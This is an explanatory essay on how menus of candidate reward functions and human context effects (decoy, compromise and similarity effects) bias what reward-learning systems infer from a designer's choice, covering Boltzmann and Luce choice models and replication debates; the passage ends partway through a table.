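# How the menu of candidate objectives biases what an AI system infers from a designer's choice

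## What does a learner infer when a designer picks one objective from a menu?

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a program infers what a person wants from what the person does. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. A formula called the reward function assigns a number to whatever the agent does. Whoever writes this formula sets the agent's objective, and people often write it badly. Some methods therefore have the designer pick from a short menu of candidate reward functions instead of writing a finished one, and treat the pick as a clue to what the designer really wants.

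How much a learner can infer from the designer's choice depends on its model of how people choose. The usual model makes the strong assumption that the odds of choosing one candidate over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. Research on human choice has found that people's choices sometimes violate this assumption.

### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of reading a designer's reward function as a clue to what the designer wants. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for this and tries it out in a world of grass, dirt and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight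 in.

The true reward is what Alice actually wants, lava included, and no program can observe it. The proxy reward is the formula she chose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy as an observation about the true reward, and they connect the two through behaviour. A designer is likely to choose a proxy, they assume, to the extent that the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward. In symbols:

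$$P(w \mid r, M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_r(w)\big)}{\sum_{w' \in M} \exp\big(\beta\, V_r(w')\big)}, \qquad V_r(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid w)}\big[r(\xi)\big]$$

Here $w$ is a proxy reward, in practice a list of weights on features such as distance or terrain. $r$ is a candidate true reward, and $M$ is the set of proxies the designer could have chosen. A trajectory, $\xi$, is everything the agent does in one run, and $\pi(\cdot \mid w)$ is the distribution of trajectories from an agent optimising $w$ in training. So $V_r(w)$ is the expected true reward of the behaviour $w$ produces. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the designer picks the better proxy, from choosing at random when $\beta$ is zero to always choosing the best as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. AI researchers call this the Boltzmann model, after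 a physics formula of the same form.

Bayes' rule then runs the formula backwards:

$$P(r \mid w, M) \propto P(w \mid r, M)\, P(r)$$

The prior, $P(r)$, is the probability the learner gives each candidate true reward before seeing the pick. The likelihood, $P(w \mid r, M)$, is the probability of that pick if $r$ were the true reward. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the learner's updated probabilities.

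Suppose one hypothesis is that Alice does not mind lava, and another is that she hates it. The training world contains no lava, so each proxy earns the same true reward under both hypotheses. Her choice of proxy is therefore equally likely under either one, and the posterior leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the prior. The robot remains uncertain about lava, as it should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with a cautious planner, which optimises for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior. They tested the combination in a gridworld called Lavaland, with training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps that were 5% lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that optimised the proxy literally. However, the planner would also avoid an unforeseen benefit, such as a pot of gold, because it avoids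 unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad.

The team wrote that their designer model was relatively simple and implicitly treated mistakes as independent. They left systematic mistakes and experiments with people to later work.

### From one large choice to many small menus

Inverse reward design is difficult to compute because the denominator sums over every proxy the designer might have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find the behaviour that proxy produces. Even with unlimited computing power, a designer's final choice would reveal which behaviour is best in training but very little about how the inferior ones compare with each other.

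*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addressed both problems by replacing one large choice with a series of small ones. The learner shows the designer a menu of a few proxies, updates its posterior on the pick, and chooses the next menu based on what it is still uncertain about. The denominator has only as many terms as the menu has options. Small menus can also reveal more in total. If the designer is perfectly reliable, a single pick from five proxies has five possible outcomes, whereas a series of two-option menus can reveal the designer's full ranking of the five, out of 120 possible rankings.

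Mindermann and colleagues use the example of a program that shops for flights. Alice wants cheap tickets, but she would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). Her true reward for a ticket is therefore minus the price, minus 5 for a layover, minus 3 for a red-eye. The prices and trade-offs are theirs, while the layovers and overnight legs below are one way to fill in the missing details consistently with their example.

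| Training flight | Layover | Red-eye | Alice's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars | yes | yes | −14 |
| 7 dollars | no | yes | −10 |
| 8 dollars | yes | no | −13 |

Alice begins with a proxy that puts a weight of −1 on price and ignores everything else. The program buys the 6-dollar flight. She notices that it has a layover and adds a weight of −5 for stops, and the program then buys the 7-dollar flight she wants. She considers the job done. Her proxy still puts no weight on red-eyes, but she saw nothing in training that drew her attention to this. Once deployed, the program has to choose between a cheap overnight flight and a slightly more expensive daytime one, and it buys the overnight flight, which she doesn't want.

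Plain inverse reward design does not solve her problem. The learner can infer from her proxy only that the 7-dollar flight is the best of the three, which would be true even if she had no objection to red-eyes (the rewards would then be −11, −7 and −13).

So the learner composes a menu of two proxies that both ignore stops. Proxy A has a weight of −3 on price and −1 on red-eyes, while proxy B has −1 on price and −3 on red-eyes. A program that optimises A buys the 6-dollar flight, and one that optimises B buys the 8-dollar flight. Neither proxy gets Alice the ticket she would most like, so she has to compare two flights she would otherwise have passed over. She picks B because the 8-dollar flight is worth −13 to her and the 6-dollar flight is worth −14. Both flights have a layover, so the learner can infer that avoiding a red-eye is worth more to her than the 2-dollar difference in price.

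The Boltzmann model makes this a matter of degree. Suppose a learner starts with equal probability on two hypotheses, that avoiding a red-eye is worth 3 dollars to Alice and that it is worth nothing to her, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Alice would then pick B with probability 62% if she minds red-eyes and 27% if she does not. If she picks B, the probability that she minds rises from 50% to 70%. A second identical choice would raise it to 84%.

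### Tests with a simulated designer

Mindermann and colleagues evaluated the method in two toy domains. One was a flight shop with 100 flights, each described by 20 randomly drawn features. The other, "Chilly World", was a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, where the agent should approach the hot objects and avoid the cold ones. The learner made 20 queries about a single training environment. After each answer, the team measured the learner's regret on unseen test environments, meaning the true reward it lost by acting on its current estimate.

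On the first question, the learner learned more from larger menus. But even randomly composed small menus overtook the single large choice after as few as five questions, because by then the learner mostly knew which behaviour was best in training and needed comparisons among the rest. Menus of five that the software selected to be informative did better still. The team also tried questions in which the designer sets one, two or three weights while the others stay fixed. The software limited each adjustable weight to a few values, so three weights gave a menu of 27 reward functions. Although these questions were all about simple linear rewards, the learner could use them to recover a true reward that had hundreds of interaction terms.

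The "designer" in these experiments was a computer program that sampled its answers from the same likelihood the learner used to interpret them, with $\beta$ set to 0.5 for both. The experiments therefore show that Bayes' rule recovers the true reward when the model of the designer is exactly right. They could not show whether a menu's composition distorts people's answers, because the program was not susceptible to that distortion. Mindermann and colleagues left studies with real users to future work, including a test of their conjecture that people choose more accurately from a small set than from a large one. They also acknowledged that one result, the advantage of larger menus in total regret over a run of questions, depends on the unrealistic assumption that people answer large menus as well as small ones.

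The simulated designer's choices were probably not very noisy either. Taken at face value, the published parameters (20 features and weights between −9 and 9) imply that two flights drawn at random typically differ by about 30 points of true reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, a 30-point gap makes the odds of choosing the better flight more than three million to one. Chance would have affected the choice only when two options were nearly tied.

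Real practitioners are less dependable. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with reinforcement-learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. When they saw only the formulas, they chose the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how closely each function reproduced an expert's ranking of 12 runs, and to 95% with a plot of the rankings as well. Only the information shown with the options had changed, but in the Boltzmann model, going from 65% to 93% on gaps of the same size means a fourfold rise in $\beta$.

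Participants also varied widely. Three of the 11 made no mistakes with the formulas alone, and over half did no better than chance, so no single $\beta$ describes the group. The study did not use the picks to infer a true reward, and its menus had at most two options. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had practitioners tune a reward function by hand for a lunar-landing game, so it has no menus.

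### The Luce choice rule and independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Boltzmann model is a special case of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. Under the Luce choice rule, each option $a$ has a fixed positive value $v(a)$ of its own, and a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total value on the menu. Setting $v(a) = \exp(\beta V_r(a))$ gives the likelihood above. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out, the Boltzmann model consequently obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options do not change when other options join or leave the menu. The proof takes two lines. Write $Z_M$ for the denominator, the sum over the whole menu $M$. For any two options $a$ and $b$ on it,

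$$\frac{P(a \mid M)}{P(b \mid M)} = \frac{\exp(\beta V_r(a)) / Z_M}{\exp(\beta V_r(b)) / Z_M}$$

$$= \exp\big(\beta\,[V_r(a) - V_r(b)]\big)$$

The menu enters only through $Z_M$, and $Z_M$ cancels.

In the flight example, Alice picks B with probability 62% and A with probability 38%, so the odds of B over A are about 1.65 to 1. If the menu also includes a proxy C that buys the 7-dollar flight, her favourite, she picks C with probability 74%, B with 16% and A with 10%. The odds of B over A are still about 1.65 to 1, because under this rule a new option reduces the probabilities of all existing options by the same proportion.

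Conversely, if a person picks every option with some positive probability and the odds between any two options never vary with the menu, their choices follow the Luce choice rule. One can recover the rule by choosing a reference option and defining each option's value as its odds against that reference. For practical purposes, then, a method that assumes either the Luce rule or menu-independent odds has assumed both.

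The learner still takes account of which options Alice turned down and what each would have been worth to her. Had she picked B from the menu of three, the probability that she minds red-eyes would have risen from 50% to 80%, compared with 70% for the menu of two, because she would be much less likely to pass over the 7-dollar flight if red-eyes did not bother her. But the learner cannot represent an option that changes how she sees the other two. In that sense, a Bayesian reward learner that assumes the Luce choice rule whatever the menu contains is a context-blind learner.

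The assumption also applies to choices outside menus of reward functions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of the ways researchers had tried to learn rewards from people. It combines a set of options, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, and the Boltzmann model of how people choose among the options. Somebody who demonstrates a task has in effect chosen one trajectory out of all possible ones. Somebody who hits the off switch has chosen a robot that stops now over one that carries on. The formula also covers spoken instructions, physical corrections, praise and punishment, as well as inverse reward design, where the options are proxy rewards. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices come, on average, within a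 fixed margin of the best available reward.

They also warn about options that nobody lists explicitly. A learner has to guess what else a person could have demonstrated or said, and it may guess wrong. A written menu removes that risk because the learner knows what was on it, but the odds between two options can still depend on a third.

The most common form of feedback is a comparison between two items, for which the Luce choice rule is called the Bradley-Terry model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026), an overview, still presents this model as the basis for learning a reward from people's preferences between a language model's answers. Each question shows only two items, so no third item can change the odds between them. The rule's assumption that a third item wouldn't change those odds still matters across questions, because the learner gives an item the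 same value in every pair.

### Menus that language models write

The menus proposed by Mindermann and colleagues drew on a space of reward functions that somebody had to specify. Language models can now write the candidates, and in several recent systems a person chooses among them. These systems differ a good deal in how they interpret the choice.

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025), a user asks a four-legged robot for, say, a "happy" walk, and GPT-4 proposes several reward functions, each a list of five numbers that set the speed, body pitch and gait. The user watches and ranks the resulting walks, and the learner fits a final reward function to the rankings under the Bradley-Terry model. In simulation, as few as four queries were enough, and the method's error relative to an expert's intended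 settings was about half that of ordinary preference learning (0.223 versus 0.455). In trials with people, users preferred the method's walks 76% of the time.

This system's method of learning from a ranking relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives. The user sees every candidate before ranking any. The learner then splits the ranking into pairs, six for four candidates, and scores each pair as if the user had seen only those two. If a poor walk in the set made a similar but better one look good, the learner would credit the better one with extra reward.

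*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the method of Mindermann and colleagues and does not use a language model. Its program draws candidate reward weights from its current posterior, computes the path a robot would take under each, and shows a person the pair of paths expected to be most informative. The person never sees the weights, but each path stands for the reward function that produced it. The update uses the Boltzmann model with no adjustable $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing $\beta$ at 1. The program recovered rewards more accurately than earlier methods, both in simulation and in a user study. Each menu had only two paths, so the study did not test the effect of adding a third.

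*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) instead leaves out the choice model. In each round, a language model writes six reward functions, and the program trains an agent on each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst, and both picks go into the prompt for the next round. No formula connects the picks to a true reward, so any assumptions the system makes about human choice are implicit in the language model.

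The approach worked in small trials. Yu and colleagues had a volunteer guide a simulated humanoid towards a natural jump, and 17 of 20 judges preferred the result to that of a version without feedback. But one of the volunteer's choices fits poorly with any model in which people pick the behaviour with the highest true reward. In the first round, some videos showed the figure getting off the ground by lifting one leg. The volunteer instead chose one in which it tried to jump with both legs and never left the floor. The volunteer seems to have chosen it for what the attempt might lead to, but a Boltzmann learner would have wrongly treated the choice as a judgement that the failed jump was better.

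Other designers have had a model do the picking instead of a person. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had one OpenAI model write reward functions for a racing game and another compare the trained drivers in pairs, using video and driving data. A Bradley-Terry model, the same choice rule as before, turned the comparisons into a ranking. A human saw only the winner and commented on it in words.

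*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the most developed model of the person in this group. Because people cannot attend to everything at once, it replaces the single $\beta$ with a separate one for each feature. Before asking a question, the robot can tell the user what to look at, such as how close it comes to a person while carrying coffee. These explanations improved the recovered rewards in the paper's user study. The learner sets $\beta$ to zero for every feature the robot did not mention, so what the robot tells the user can change the odds between two paths. If the same formula were extended to three paths, the odds between any two of them would still not depend on the third.

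## How can an added option change the choice between the others?

Suppose a designer is choosing an objective for a delivery robot. For each candidate on the menu, she sees how the robot would behave and its scores out of 10 for speed and safety. One candidate makes the robot careful (speed 4, safety 6) and another makes it brisk (speed 6, safety 4). If a hundred designers split evenly between these two, a context-blind learner would treat them as equally good and predict that the split between them would stay even whatever other candidates were added.

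Psychologists and marketing researchers have described three kinds of added option that can change how people choose between the original two. In the table below, the careful objective is the target and the brisk one is the competitor.

| Objective | Speed | Safety | Compared with the target | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 6 | | |
| Competitor | 6 | 4 | faster, less safe | |
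| Decoy | 3 | 5 | slower and less safe | gains (decoy effect) |
| Extreme option | 2 | 8 | much slower, much safer | gains (compromise effect) |
| Near-copy | 4.1 | 5.9 | almost the same | loses (similarity effect) |

All three additions are closer to the target than to the competitor, but the decoy and the extreme option help the target while the near-copy hurts it.

Let $r$ be the relative share of the target on the menu of two, $r'$ its relative share once an option $X$ has joined, and $x$ the proportion of people who pick $X$. The target's actual share of the larger menu is then

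$$P(T \mid \{T, C, X\}) = r'(1 - x)$$

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires $r' = r$, so all three effects break it. Regularity requires only that $r'(1-x)$ be no larger than $r$, and likewise for the competitor. If $r$ is 50% and 2% of people pick the decoy, a relative share above about 51% breaks regularity. If 20% pick the extreme option, the relative share has to exceed 62.5% to break it. A decoy effect therefore usually breaks regularity, because hardly anyone picks the decoy, whereas a compromise effect may or may not. The similarity effect is compatible with regularity, because the near-copy takes support from the target and the competitor's share need not rise.

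### Close substitutes

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the problem of close substitutes in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell his example in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. A music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of the Debussy quartet more often picks the Beethoven. If a second recording of the Eighth is added, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, the choices that went to the first recording are split between the two, and the Debussy becomes the most likely choice of the three. The behaviour in this thought experiment is not irrational.

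Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) give a numerical example of a similar case in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*. A traveller who does not care about colour picks any one bus over a train 60% of the time. Offered the train and three buses of different colours, the traveller might still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. The Luce choice rule cannot reproduce these shares. To match the 60% figure, the values of each bus and the train must be in a ratio of 3 to 2, so the rule predicts that the train's share will fall to 2/11, or 18%.

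The psychologist Amos Tversky explained the effect in 1972 with a model called elimination by aspects. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks. A person picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its importance, drops every option that lacks it, and continues until one option is left. Suppose that the target and its near-copy share the aspect "careful", with a weight of 0.9, and that each also has a small aspect of its own, with a weight of 0.1. The competitor has the aspect "brisk", with a weight of 1. On the menu of two, the target and the competitor each have a total weight of 1 and a 50% chance. Once the near-copy $S$ joins, the target's chance is

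$$P(T \mid \{T, C, S\}) = \frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5}{0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 1} \approx 0.26$$

The 0.5 is there because a person who attends to "careful" still has to choose between the target and the near-copy. The target and the near-copy each get 26%, and the competitor stays at 48%. The Luce choice rule would have given each of the three options a third.

In Tversky's model, the similarity effect arises because a person's attention shifts between attributes, but it can also appear in a group whose members all have fixed priorities. Suppose half the designers care mostly about safety and half about speed. Adding a second careful objective splits the choices of the first half and leaves the other half's unchanged, so the original careful objective loses share relative to the fast one. Economists model this by letting the weights on the attributes differ from person to person. These differences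 matter when a learner pools answers from many designers. If it questions only one, the similarity effect is a problem only if that designer's own attention shifts.

Regularity is the better test of whether individuals are changing their minds. If adding an option never raises any person's probability of picking the target, it cannot raise the group's average either, however varied the group. Elimination by aspects also obeys regularity. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that no experiment had disconfirmed regularity.

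### Decoys

Some hypothetical counterexamples to regularity already existed. For example, a diner who refuses on principle to order the most expensive dish may switch to it once a more expensive one is added to the menu. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) set out to produce violations of regularity that didn't depend on such a rule. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. In the beer question, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Each of the four kinds of decoy either tied with the target on one attribute or was worse on both.

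| Kind of decoy | Beer: price, quality | Robot equivalent: speed, safety | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1.80, 40 | 3, 6 | 13 points |
| Extreme range | $1.80, 30 | 2, 6 | 13 points |
| Frequency | $2.20, 50 | 4, 5 | 4 points |
| Range and frequency | $2.20, 40 | 3, 5 | 8 points |

Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The share rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of product, target and decoy, which violates regularity. The students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time.

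Huber and colleagues considered several explanations. A range decoy widens the spread of scores on the attribute where the target is weak, which might make the competitor's lead there look smaller. If this were the only cause, the extreme range decoy should have worked better than the moderate one, but it did not. A frequency decoy adds another level on the attribute where the target is strong, which might draw attention to that attribute, but this kind of decoy had the weakest effect. People might also compare the options in pairs and favor the one that wins the most comparisons, which would help the target because it easily beats the decoy.

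The effect was much smaller within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students answered the questions again without the decoys. They had chosen the target 56% of the time with a decoy present, and chose it 53% of the time without one. Of the 109 switches between target and competitor, 63% were from the target to the competitor, as expected when the decoy is removed. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

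Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed that a decoy could raise or lower the same product's share. A $1.90 beer had a 31% share against a single better and more expensive rival. Its share rose to 43% when the menu included a decoy that was inferior to the $1.90 beer, and fell to 19% when the decoy was inferior to the rival instead. Simonson's explanation was that people who are unsure of their preferences choose whatever is easiest to justify, and an option is easy to justify when it is clearly better than another. Changing which product the decoy was inferior to shifted a product's share by about 17 percentage points more among students who expected their classmates to evaluate their choices than among students who answered in confidence. A designer who has to defend an objective to colleagues is in a similar position to the students who expected to be evaluated.

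### Middle options

Simonson used the same idea to predict the compromise effect, since a middle option is also easy to defend. Among 372 students choosing in five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was not, and the difference was significant in 9 of 11 cases. Many of the comparisons were between menus that contained different products, which may explain part of the gap.

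The cleanest comparison added an option that students could see but not choose. Students chose between two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one lasting 14 hours with a 4% risk. When only these two were listed, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. That share rose to 66% when the page also listed an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, which made the 12-hour battery the middle option. It fell to 40% when the page instead listed an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, which put the 14-hour battery in the middle.

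In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between real cameras from a shopping catalogue. When the options were a $170 Minolta and a $240 one, half the group chose each. A second group was also offered a $470 model, and 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $240 one was 72%, up from 50% in the first group. Its share of the whole group also rose, by 7 points, but with just over 100 people in each group this could easily be chance. The result is therefore strong evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives but weak evidence against regularity.

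Differences in taste probably don't explain the camera result. If people simply varied in how much they cared about quality, the top model should have drawn most of its buyers from the middle one, which is more similar to it. Instead, the cheapest camera lost the most buyers. Simonson and Tversky proposed that people compare each option with the others on the menu and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. Suppose a disadvantage counts double in the robot example. On the menu of two, the target and the competitor each have a 2-point advantage and a 2-point disadvantage, so both score 2 − 4 = −2. When the extreme option is added, the target's advantages over the other two total 4 points, as do its disadvantages, so it scores 4 − 8 = −4. The competitor's advantages and disadvantages each total 6, so it scores 6 − 12 = −6. The target, now the middle option, comes out ahead because its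 disadvantages are small.

People can also avoid one extreme more than the other. When the choice was between a cheap cassette player and an expensive one, 51% chose the cheap one and 49% the expensive one. When a mid-priced model was added, the cheap one's share fell to 9%, but the expensive one's fell only to 43%. Simonson and Tversky speculated that people mind the worst quality on a menu more than the highest price, because quality is what they are shopping for. If designers think of safety as these shoppers may think of quality, adding a moderate objective could make them avoid the least safe candidate without making them much less likely to choose the slowest one.

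### Comparing options in pairs

None of the explanations so far accounts for all three effects. Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects cannot produce a compromise effect. The weighting of disadvantages that Tversky and Simonson later formalised cannot produce a similarity effect. More recent models are meant to explain all three with a single process, in which a person compares pairs of options, one attribute at a time, until one option is far enough ahead.

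Eye-tracking studies support this account. People look back and forth between two options on one attribute before moving on, most often between the options that are most alike. Noguchi and Stewart (2018) built the model in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* around these findings. In the model, an option gains one unit of evidence each time it wins a comparison, however large the margin. People notice a 10% advantage only half the time but a 20% advantage almost always. The table gives a simplified version of the model, in which the designer makes each comparison once and overlooks differences of less than 10%.

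| Added option | Wins for the target | Wins for the competitor | Wins for the added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | |
| Decoy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Near-copy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Extreme option | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The decoy gives the target two extra wins and the competitor only one. The near-copy gives the competitor an extra win and the target none, because the two careful objectives are too alike for either to beat the other. In the compromise effect all three options tie, so counting wins does not explain it. The full model relies on attention to explain this effect. People evaluate an option more often when it has close neighbours, and the middle option has one on either side.

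The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, which Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues introduced in 2014, also compares options in pairs, but it accounts for the size of each difference. It gives more weight to attributes on which two options are close, on the assumption that people attend more to differences that are hard to detect. Evidence for each option then builds up at a steady rate from a random starting point, and the person chooses the first option to reach a threshold. If the person is in a hurry and the threshold is low, the choice depends more on the random starting points and less on the other options on the menu.

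Decision by sampling also suggests that a decoy effect should grow with deliberation. In the simplified version, a designer who made one comparison at random and took the winner would pick the target half the time, the competitor a third of the time and the decoy a sixth. The more comparisons she made, the more reliably she would pick the target. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2020) predict the opposite in *Deviations of rational choice*. In their model, options switch on and off in a person's mind and influence each other, and the person chooses as soon as exactly one is on. If the process ran for long enough before the choice, the options' influence on each other would wear off and the probabilities would take the Boltzmann form. Giving a designer more time would therefore make the problem worse under decision by sampling but better under their model.

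How people compare options also depends on how the options are presented. *Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction Effect* reports that decoys sometimes helped the target and sometimes hurt it, and links the fragility of context effects to this flexibility in how people compare options.

How easily options can be compared affects choices even when there are only two. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment with three gambles of nearly equal expected value: a 29% chance of $3 (A), a 5% chance of $17.50 (B) and a 9% chance of $9.70 (C). People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. The Luce choice rule predicts from those two figures that they would prefer A to C 79% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. A likely reason is that B and C offer similar chances of winning, so people focus on the prizes, which makes B look much better than C. A learner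 that uses only pairwise choices avoids the effects of decoys and middle options, but it can still misestimate how much better one objective is than another.

Earlier questions can also influence a choice. In Noguchi and Stewart's model, people compare an option's scores with ones they remember as well as with those in front of them. They cite a study that offered shoppers leaving a supermarket a choice between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between those two amounts, the more likely the shopper was to choose the 15% chance of £1.50. A reward learner that asks 20 questions in a row, like that of Mindermann and colleagues, gives the designer many earlier scores to compare new options with.

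### The menu as information

Context effects need not be mistakes. Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that someone making the best use of unreliable judgements should show these effects. In their model, a person estimates each option's overall value with some error, but can also judge which of two options is better on a single attribute. Using both kinds of evidence gives better results on average than using the estimates alone, and it makes preferences depend on which other options are available.

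Suppose the designer considers all six possible overall rankings of the target, the competitor and the decoy equally likely. She then notices that the target beats the decoy on both speed and safety, which rules out the three rankings that place the decoy above the target. In two of the remaining three, the target also ranks above the competitor. The probability that the target is better than the competitor has therefore risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so she is right to favour it.

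Whether the designer's reasoning is sound depends on how the decoy got onto the menu. If somebody always adds an objective slightly worse than the target, its presence is no evidence of how good the target is. Experimenters add decoys this way, and software that selects menus to learn from the designer's answers doesn't choose them at random either. So a habit that serves people well in ordinary life could mislead them in both settings.

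Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues (2017), in *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*, offer a different theory, in which people use the menu to learn what scores are normal. The value of a score is the amount by which it changes the person's estimate of the average:

$$V = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_R^2}\,(R - \mu)$$

Here $R$ is the score, $\mu$ is the average the person expects, $\sigma_C^2$ is the person's uncertainty about that average, and $\sigma_R^2$ is how much individual scores vary around it. Suppose the designer expects an average safety score of 5 and both variances are 1. If she looks at the target first, its safety score of 6 has a value of 0.5. If she looks first at the extreme option, which scores 8, she then expects an average of 6.5, and the target's 6 has a value of about −0.17. The model assumes that people consider the scores in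 a random order and add up the values across attributes. Its predictions closely resemble the decoy, compromise and similarity effects and the effects of earlier choices. Updating an estimate by Bayes' rule is rational, but the model also assumes that people treat surprise as a measure of worth, and choosing this way need not lead to better options.

Simonson and Tversky found evidence both for and against the idea that people learn from the menu. In one experiment, some people first chose between computers for which extra memory cost 4 dollars a kilobyte, and others between computers for which it cost 50 cents. Everyone then chose between computers for which it cost 2 dollars. Of those who had seen the high price, 52% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen the low price. This could be sensible, because the earlier prices suggest whether 2 dollars is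 a good deal. But earlier offers had a similar effect on choices between gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or CDs, even though those offers gave people no reason to value a coupon differently.

They also found a decoy effect when people had examined all the products beforehand. Participants studied five microwave ovens and then chose from two or three of them. Adding a Panasonic with a 10% discount raised the share who chose a smaller Panasonic with a 35% discount from 43% to 60%. Because both groups had already seen all the ovens, participants could not have learned anything new about the market from the larger menu. It might still have helped people who were unsure how to weigh size against price, which is the uncertainty that matters in Howes's argument.

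A designer may well want both speed and safety without having decided how much speed she would give up for an extra point of safety. If the extreme option joins the menu, she can see that the robot could be much safer than either original candidate would make it, and how much speed she would lose. If she then switches from the brisk objective to the careful one, her second choice may be closer to what she wants than her first. Correcting for the shift as if it were a bias would discard a real change of mind. A context-blind learner would also go wrong, because it treats both choices as evidence of a single true reward and would average her old view with her new one.

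If a decoy prompts the same move, she has probably learned less, since an objective that is worse than the target in every way does not extend what the robot can do. But the two moves look identical in the learner's data. The learner could distinguish them by asking again without the added option, or with a decoy that is worse than the competitor instead of the target. Her preference for the target should persist if she changed her mind, and fade or reverse if it depended on the menu. Huber and colleagues nearly ran such a test when they removed the decoys after two weeks, but a student who stayed with the target might have been persuaded by the first menu or just remembered the earlier answer.

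## How well has the decoy effect replicated?

For three decades after Huber and colleagues found it among business students, the decoy effect seemed to be one of the most reliable findings in research on choice. Other researchers reported it in gambles, hiring decisions and policy questions, and even in honeybees and slime moulds. Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational* (2008) devotes most of its opening chapter to the effect and reports that a decoy raised the target's share from 32% to 84% in Ariely's own MBA class. In August 2014, the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two papers that reported mostly failed attempts to find the effect in more lifelike choices.

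The argument that followed is largely about how options are presented. This matters here because people who choose among objectives see them in very different forms. Some of Muslimani and colleagues' participants saw a numerical score for each reward function, whereas Yu and colleagues' volunteer watched videos of trained agents. A decoy that influences choices in one format may have no effect in the other.

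### Numbers, pictures and tastes

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), the longer of the two papers, reported 38 studies. The first 19 used options that people could taste, look at or recognise, and none produced a decoy effect. In one, some participants chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a fruit-flavoured drink, while others could also pick a grape drink mixed at half strength. Adding the weaker drink lowered the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%. Another study added a mouldy orange to a choice between an apple and an orange.

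Most of these studies were weak tests on their own. Half had 241 participants or fewer, and a study with 241 would detect a gain of 9 percentage points, the average in Huber and colleagues' experiment, less than a third of the time. Together, the 19 provide stronger evidence. On a simple average, the target's share fell from 52% to 46% when the decoy was added to the menu, and 6% of people picked the decoy. Independence of irrelevant alternatives predicts a fall to 49%, so the target did slightly worse than a context-blind learner would predict, whereas a decoy effect should have made it do better.

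The more informative studies kept the options the same and changed only their presentation. In one, the competitor was a 73% chance of winning $12, the target was a 28% chance of $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. Some participants read the percentages, while others saw each chance as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people chose between televisions and saw the picture quality either as a rating out of ten or as a sample image.

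| Options | How people saw chance or quality | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for about $200 or $500 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Number | 33% | 57% |
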